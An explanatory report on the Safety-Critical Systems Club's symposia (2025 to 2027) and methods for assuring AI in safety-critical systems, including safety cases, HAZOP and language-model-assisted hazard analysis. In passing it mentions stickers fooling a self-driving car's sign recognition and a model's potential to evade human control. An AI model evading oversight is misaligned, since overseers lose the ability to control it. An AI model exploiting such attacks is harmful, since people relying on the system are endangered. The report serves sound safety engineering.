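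The example was meant to feed into a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can discuss a new technology with regulators before seeking permission to use it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran the sandbox with the Environment Agency, and they published the results in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, which also discusses a robotic glovebox. The consultancy Adelard wrote the mock safety case for the discussions. The findings are not formal regulatory positions, but they give a good idea of the questions that a case like Mulvana's would face.

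Participants saw no way to quantify the reliability of the AI component. Where its failure could be serious, they recommended assuming a failure probability of 1. The rest of the system then has to keep people safe. For an autonomous robot, the most important change would be to replace the ordinary glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any blow from the robot's arm.

They also advised operators to lock the algorithm before use, and doubted that anyone could justify a system that kept learning while it did safety-related work. Even a locked system may perform differently as its motors age or the lighting changes. If operators move it to a new task, they should assume the old training data is inadequate until they can show otherwise.

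Assuming that a neural network will fail means nobody has to prove what it will do, but this works only if engineers can build something that contains the consequences. Alexander and colleagues' imaginary hospital scanner had no safe default, and a car on a public road can't be walled off. Researchers at York have since tackled the harder question of what the learned component itself must do. According to the University of York, they used a HAZOP to find the hazards of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and are adapting AMLAS to an arm that works in a glovebox.

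### SSS'25: new problems and old tools

SSS'25 met in York from 4 to 6 February 2025. Its two themes were AI and "complexity & interconnectedness", according to the event report in the May issue of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025). Parsons illustrated the second theme with the mass computer outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *January 2025 eFlyer* (2025) announced seven speakers. The event report describes keynotes by Dewi Daniels, John McDermid, David King, Catherine Menon and Richard Hawkins, and a talk by Paula Palade of Jaguar Land Rover. It does not mention the seventh, Amy Dickens of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. She may have withdrawn, or the report may have left her out, since it covers only highlights and omits other talks that the university's account confirms.

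McDermid's keynote was on AI safety and security. He rejected the saying "if it's not secure it's not safe" as a general rule, but accepted that safety and security are closely related. For example, stickers on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car, and attackers can use AI to devise such tricks. He also described FLAGPT, an attempt to use a generative model to work out how a system might fail, based on a description of the system. For each use of AI, he presented the opportunities alongside the risks and possible safeguards. The University of York's *CfAA team brings fresh perspectives to Safety Critical Systems Symposium* (2025) adds that he wanted safety engineers to agree on a research agenda for "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Delegates then discussed the use of language models in safety-critical systems.

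Hawkins thought that safety cases mattered more than ever but that people often wrote them badly, and he cited the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod. He wanted engineers to make better use of existing techniques, such as GSN, ways of recording objections to an argument, and safety performance indicators, rather than add more. He proposed a process that combines these techniques, based on an existing six-step method for building an argument.

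He was probably right about many failings, since a new notation can't make up for a team's failure to ask how its system could hurt someone. But at the same meeting, Sepeedeh Shahbeigi pointed to a task for which the existing tools were weak. She surveyed published methods for deriving safety requirements for machine learning components, and found that it was hard to derive them systematically and to trace each one back to a hazard.

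For example, engineers may agree that a pedestrian detector must find people in 99% of images. A detector could meet that requirement while briefly losing sight of everyone now and then, which may be harmless, or while never detecting one person in a hundred, which kills people. GSN can display either requirement clearly, but somebody still has to work out what the requirement should be.

Kate Preston's talk was about hazards that component requirements would not catch. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) looks at 22 demonstrator projects from different industries. The abstract uses the example of an autonomous ship, which depends on ports, docking, maintenance and navigation services. The ship could do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous if, for example, the port expects a crew member to answer the radio.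 Preston, Sujan and Habli therefore want assurance to cover how people and organisations work with the technology, as well as its technical performance.

### How far should "safety" reach?

Preston and colleagues looked for a wider range of causes, but the resulting harm could still be an ordinary collision. Others wanted to consider more kinds of harm. The symposium had already included papers on ethics in 2015 and 2018, but the spread of AI made the issue more pressing, because governments and campaigners were using "AI safety" to cover discrimination and misinformation as well as injuries.

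In *AI Safety*, an article for the Club's newsletter, Habli and McDermid (2024) set out five possible scopes for AI safety. The narrowest covers physical and psychological harm to people, and damage to property or the environment. The second also covers whether such harm falls unfairly on some groups. The third adds social harms that directly cause those outcomes, and the fourth adds social harms that cause them indirectly. The widest covers every ethical, political and economic harm. Habli and McDermid tested these scopes on six examples.

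| What the AI does | Narrowest scope that covers it |
|---|---|
| Misreads stop signs, so that a car crashes | Traditional harms |
| Screens patients well overall but less well if they have dark skin | Traditional harms, with fairness |
| Weakens trust in doctors' judgement | Direct social causes |
| Spreads fake news that undermines regulators | Indirect social causes |
| Recommends racially biased prison sentences | Perhaps indirect causes, otherwise all harms |
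| Undermines confidence in an election | Perhaps indirect causes, otherwise all harms |

Habli and McDermid preferred the fourth scope, which includes indirect causes, because they feared that the widest scope would overwhelm existing methods. Their fear is well founded. Safety engineers normally rank a hazard by its likelihood and severity, and they can agree that two deaths are worse than one. They have no comparable scale for lost confidence in an election, and people may disagree about whether a particular loss is harmful at all. Fairness in medical screening is much easier to include, because a missed cancer is a physical harm and a team can count how many are missed in each group of patients. Prenika Anand's talk on this subject, skin cancer triage by AI, won the prize for the best five-minute talk at SSS'25.

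The Post Office's Horizon computer system did not involve AI or count as a safety system, but it led the Club to widen its remit to any system that could cause harm. The Post Office prosecuted over 700 sub-postmasters for theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases linked to faults in Horizon. In their keynote at SSS'25, Daniels and Parsons described the imprisonments, bankruptcies and suicides that followed. The courts had presumed that the computer was working correctly unless someone showed otherwise, which was hard to do against an organisation that spent £250 million on legal fees.

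Taken literally, that is close to the widest of the five scopes. Horizon most resembles the sentencing example, which Habli and McDermid hesitated to include even in the scope they preferred. But it is hard to argue that safety engineers should ignore software that helped send innocent people to prison. They also had relevant skills, since much of the case depended on whether a computer's output should be trusted. The Club has sent evidence to a government consultation on the legal presumption. It is less clear what safety engineers could do about fake news.

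Menon's keynote offered a method for some of the less familiar harms. She drew on BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, which includes stress, loss of skills and unfair treatment among ethical harms. She pointed out that ethical harm, unlike physical safety, can depend on what people believe. A bridge may be perfectly safe even if no one has tested it, but someone who believes that a care robot is spying on them is already suffering, whether or not it is. Such harms also vary from person to person, so a team has to imagine how very different people would feel about the same robot.

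With Austen Rainer, Menon adapted HAZOP to encourage this. Their Creative HAZOP (CHAZOP) applies guidewords to the parts of a story, such as plot, characters and setting. In two pilot workshops, professional authors used it on their own fiction and concluded that it helped their creativity. A second version, Ethical HAZOP (EHAZOP), is for examining AI systems. Researchers and a group of schoolchildren tried it on an assistive robot in two pilots.

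The Safety-Critical Systems Club reported that these last pilots produced "interesting insights", but not how the results compared with those of an ordinary HAZOP. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the guidewords added much to what a varied group of people would have said anyway. Engineers must also design for an ethical hazard once it has been found. Palade, who had helped to write European and international guidance on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, told the meeting that such documents gave engineers little practical help with this.

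Habli and McDermid left open whether safety engineers should take on the wider harms or a new profession should form to address them. SAINTS, a doctoral centre at York, plans to train 60 researchers in AI, safety science, law, philosophy and social science. Habli introduced it at SSS'25, where several of its first students gave five-minute talks.

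## The 2026 symposium, the 2027 programme and the share of talks on AI

SSS'26 met at the Milner Hotel in York from 10 to 12 February 2026, and its proceedings are titled *AI and Safety Critical Systems*. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2026) reported one of its largest attendances but gave no figure. The meeting was fully in person, according to Hampton's *SSS'26 Event Report* (2026).

The programme mentioned five main themes but listed only four: AI and autonomy, complexity, unmanned aircraft, and new approaches. Tuesday covered unmanned aircraft and complexity. On Wednesday, the main hall hosted talks on new approaches while workshops and tutorials ran in two other rooms. AI and autonomy took up all of Thursday. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026* lists six keynote speakers.

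| Speaker | Affiliation | Subject of the keynote |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Wright | Wright Airborne | Staying safe from "flying killer robots" |
| Odd Ivar Haugen | DNV | Complexity and assurance |
| Mikela Chatzimichailidou | University College London | Tensions between safety, innovation and sustainability |
| Harold Thimbleby | Swansea University | The legal presumption that computer evidence is reliable |
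| Simon Burton | University of York | Assurance for AI-based autonomy |
| Phil Koopman | Carnegie Mellon University | Embodied AI safety |

Thimbleby's subject was the presumption that had helped to convict the sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases. He proposed a framework for updating it.

In the programme, the Safety-Critical Systems Club called for better ways to analyse AI systems for safety and wanted safety engineers to make the best use of AI in their own work. These two tasks carry different risks. A pedestrian detector that fails may kill someone within seconds, whereas a language model that leaves a hazard out of an analysis can cause harm only if the engineers overlook the hazard too, in which case it may stay in the design for decades.

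### Assuring systems that contain AI

Burton, who convenes an international standards group on safety and AI in road vehicles, gave Thursday's opening keynote, prepared with Jie Zou and Sepeedeh Shahbeigi. The programme gives only the keynote's title, which includes the phrase "effective and reflective" to describe assurance.

The next speakers discussed the people who work alongside AI. A safety case may assume that an operator will notice a fault in time and take over. That may no longer be true a year later, if the system has run so smoothly that the operator has stopped watching closely. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) want developers to record such assumptions and the conditions under which they hold, and to keep checking them for as long as the system is in use.

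They provide two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram. A team uses them to check, across a range of scenarios, whether the design helps people anticipate what will happen and stay in control. The team repeats the exercise whenever it updates the safety case, and between updates it looks for signs that the case needs revising sooner than planned. Wagner and Carlan's safety performance indicators serve a similar purpose for an autonomous car's equipment. But a company can count the pedestrians its cars fail to detect, whereas an operator's mistaken expectation may go undetected until something goes wrong.

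### General-purpose AI and the BIG Argument

*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) examines how to assure general-purpose AI models that are bought in for safety-critical settings. Its examples include assistants that converse with patients or clinicians, and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as the car makes them. Established assurance methods start from a particular use in a particular place, but the company that trained the model did not have either in mind. The paper reviews the existing methods, restates the open problems and sets out what buyers of closed-source models should consider, though it is more a guide to the problem than a tested solution.

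They divide these considerations into "upstream" and "downstream", terms that McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, which engineers assess in the context of use, such as the road layout and speed limits for a self-driving car. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, whatever its later use, for example whether it could evade human control or produce instructions for making a bomb.

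Passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a model will pass the other. A model might reliably refuse to discuss explosives and still tell a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. A hospital that deploys the model can test for bad medical advice but can do little to stop it from discussing explosives. The hospital also depends on the developer not to change the model, since an update could invalidate all the hospital's tests.

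The paper builds on a framework that York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy set out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety, other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, and the trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the technical, social and ethical arguments so that a reader can trace how each depends on the others. A grounded case follows long-established safety practice, such as judging a system in its context and matching the effort to the risk. The framework covers both narrow components and general-purpose models, and uses York's earlier methods, SACE and AMLAS.

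Suppose a hospital wants a language model to advise nurses on which emergency patients to see first. For balance, the safety case would have to consider how often the model misses a heart attack, whether it misses more of them in women, and who can read the patients' records. The hospital will probably also claim that nurses can catch bad advice. That claim needs technical evidence that nurses can tell when the advice is wrong, and social evidence that they will feel able to overrule it. The York researchers note that people often can't see how an AI system reached its decision, and that some organisations make it hard to disagree with the system. Evidence about the model's accuracy alone wouldn't show whether nurses feel able to overrule it. Grounding would require much more evidence here than for a model that only books appointments.

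The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025) announced the framework as a "world-first comprehensive safety argument". The framework is broad and gives a team a good list of claims to support, but it doesn't supply the evidence. The hospital also can't assume that the AI will fail and rely on containing the consequences, as the nuclear regulators' sandbox advised for the glovebox, because nothing protects a patient from bad advice that a nurse has to act on within a minute. For such uses, the hospital may have to limit the model to decisions that somebody else can check in time.

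In March 2026 the same three authors proposed rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable models, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They keep the usual definition of a safety case, which ties the argument to a given context. This definition is awkward for a developer who releases one model for almost every purpose, because somebody has to decide which contexts the argument covers.

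### Koopman on embodied AI

Koopman's closing keynote was about embodied AI, which uses machine learning to act in the physical world, as robotaxis and household robots do. His presentation on the same subject for the Embedded Online Conference, *Embodied AI Safety*, covers safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human factors. He also wants engineers to treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together, rather than as a matter of optimising risk.

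The difference is easiest to see with several kinds of harm, whose risks are R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₖ. An engineer who optimises tries to make the total as small as possible:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ

An engineer who works with constraints sets a limit L for each kind of harm and requires every one of them to hold:

Rᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every i

In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, five of them children near schools. Robotaxis would kill 70, including 20 children near schools. The first engineer would approve the robotaxis because total deaths would fall by 30%, but the second would not if the limit on deaths near schools is five.

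Refusing the robotaxis would mean 30 more deaths a year, which is an obvious objection to the constraint. But the company can also use the constraint to find an improvement. If it keeps its cars away from schools, they kill 50 people elsewhere, and human drivers still kill five children near schools. The total of 55 deaths is lower than under either of the original choices. Such a solution won't always exist, and someone still has to decide where to set each limit. Even so, Koopman's approach stops a developer from using a good average to hide a danger to one group.

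### Using AI to do safety work

The engineering consultancy BMT tested whether a language model could help with a HAZOP. In an ordinary HAZOP, a team might apply the guideword "less" to the flow of water through a filter, then ask what could cause the reduced flow, what would follow and what safeguards exist. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a model do the early stages of this work for a portable water production system.

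Fulford and colleagues combined several ways of prompting the model. Multi-step prompting divides the job into a series of requests. In "chain of thought" prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while in "atom of thought" prompting it splits a problem into small questions to answer separately. "Few-shot" prompts include worked examples to imitate. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. In their abstract, Fulford and colleagues conclude that caution is still necessary, but they give no scores.

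*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, a paper from outside the symposium, does give scores. All four models tested produced worksheets that closely resembled a reference analysis, with F1 scores above 86%. An F1 score combines precision P, the share of the output that matches the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference that the output covers:

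F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. Gemini wrote the most, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, an engineer would have to find and discard about 21 to keep the other 13. The two results are probably compatible because HAZOP worksheets use much the same vocabulary, so a model can use the right wording even when it gets the physics wrong. The Hull researchers' monitor for wind turbine advice had similar trouble with sentences that look alike.

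The models also tended to suggest procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check a valve. Engineers generally trust these less than a physical device that relieves pressure automatically. Price was not an obstacle, since the cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two other kinds of safety analysis by themselves, one of which was Leveson's STPA. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT generally did better. Models have improved quickly since then, and current ones may well write better analyses, but engineers still need a way to tell whether an analysis is complete.

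In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (2025), Seldon had language models produce hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements from descriptions of real systems, and compared the results with the work of experienced engineers. This comparison is useful because experts who only review a model's list can easily spot a silly hazard but may not notice a missing one. A separate human analysis gives them something to check the list against, but it also removes most of the time saved, so it makes more sense for evaluating a tool than for routine use. Seldon concluded that the models could support engineers with documentation, tracing requirements and passing on knowledge, but should not replace them.

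BMT's other paper dealt with accidents at sea. In *Towards predictive accident prevention*, Riley, Smithson Whitehead and Wylie (2025) used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Given a new incident, their system searches The Nautical Institute's reports for similar ones by comparing vectors, as the Hull monitor did. It adds those reports and their lessons to the prompt as examples, and the model writes lessons for the new incident. Users can also read the old reports.

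Initial findings suggested that the system was much better at matching similar incidents than the search on the institute's website. Its lessons, written by Gemma 3 4B, a small model that runs without an internet connection, rivalled those written by a person and by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so equalling it by February 2026 was unremarkable for a large model, but it is more useful in one that could run on a ship's own computer. However, Riley and colleagues tested lessons written after an incident. To prevent an incident, the crew would have to recognise the danger beforehand, describe it to the system and act on the answer.

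### Counting the talks

The final SSS'26 programme has 30 talks in the main hall, including the keynotes and a lunchtime talk but not the armchair chats. Thirteen of them (43%) are on AI or autonomy. Eleven of these are in Thursday's two AI and autonomy sessions. The other two, on Wednesday, are Carmen Carlan and Mark Sujan's talk on large language models in safety-critical domains and a talk on the remaining risk of automated driving.

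Counting every title that names AI, a type of AI such as machine learning, or autonomy (including automated driving), regardless of session, gives the same total. None of the 20 papers in dblp's contents list for SSS'12 qualifies under this rule. Two variations show how much the count depends on the definition.

| What counts | SSS'12 | SSS'26 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles that name AI or autonomy | 0 of 20 (0%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
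| The same, plus unmanned aircraft | 1 of 20 (5%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| The first rule, with Wednesday's workshops and tutorials added to the total | no parallel sessions in the list | 13 of 41 (32%) |

The increase is large under all three definitions. Part of it may be fashion, because speakers had more reason to put "AI" in a title in 2026 than in 2012. The comparison also sets papers in a book against talks in a programme, and the organisers had changed how they chose most of the speakers. These differences could account for a few talks, but are very unlikely to account for thirteen.

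It is harder to say when the change happened. Published accounts of SSS'25 describe at least three talks that would qualify, by McDermid, Shahbeigi and Preston, but leave out too many others to give a share. The Club's citation index is too incomplete to give shares for the years between.

Judging by their titles and abstracts, six of the 13 AI talks in 2026 are about assuring AI or autonomous systems: those by Burton, Post, Feakins and Koopman, one on automated driving and one on ships. Another six are about using AI. These are the BMT and Seldon papers and talks on engineers' views on adopting AI, a set of AI-based development tools, and the monitoring of data from space robots. Carlan and Sujan's title mentions qualification, assurance and practical limits, and could fit either group. The total number of AI talks is therefore about twice the number on whether AI systems themselves are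 safe.

Most of the other 17 talks would have suited an earlier symposium. Engineers from EDF described using static analysis, which checks software without running it, and justifying the use of ready-made computer devices in nuclear plants. Other talks covered formal methods, human factors and a new measure of software complexity. Quantum technology was one of the few subjects that would have been out of place in 2012.

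### What the Club has planned for SSS'27

The symposium returns to Bristol from 9 to 11 February 2027, at the Harbour Hotel. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *35th Safety Critical Systems Symposium (SSS'27)*, the provisional schedule has three parallel tracks on all three days for the first time, with over 65 talks, workshops and tutorials. SSS'26 had about 41, counted the same way. The Club tells exhibitors to expect more than 180 safety practitioners, so some sessions may have small audiences.

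Seven keynotes are planned, and four have AI in their titles, compared with two of the six in 2026. Hawkins will present the BIG Argument. At SSS'25 he asked engineers to make better use of the techniques they already had, and the framework largely does this, although it also calls for arguments about more than safety. Catherine Menon's talk is titled "What we talk about when we talk about AI", and Mario Trapp of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS will speak on safe AI architectures.

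Koopman's title, which the Club has yet to confirm, says that people will inevitably have to handle the rare cases that an embodied AI system cannot. If he is right, the safety case for a robotaxi depends partly on whether a person can understand an unfamiliar situation quickly enough to help. Post and colleagues want developers to keep checking assumptions of this sort.

Christopher Burr of the Turing Institute will ask what counts as evidence for "agentic digital twins". A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep matched to a real object, and an agentic one can also act on its own. His talk would be a fifth keynote on AI, although its title doesn't contain the word. The remaining two keynotes are by John Holmes of the air traffic company NATS, on fitting new kinds of aircraft into British airspace, and David Slater, on modelling how systems function.

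The Club lists fourteen key themes. The first is "Using AI", and the others include ethics, cyber-security and electromagnetic compatibility. Assuring AI has no theme of its own, so talks on it will presumably come under assurance cases, uncrewed systems or safety engineering.
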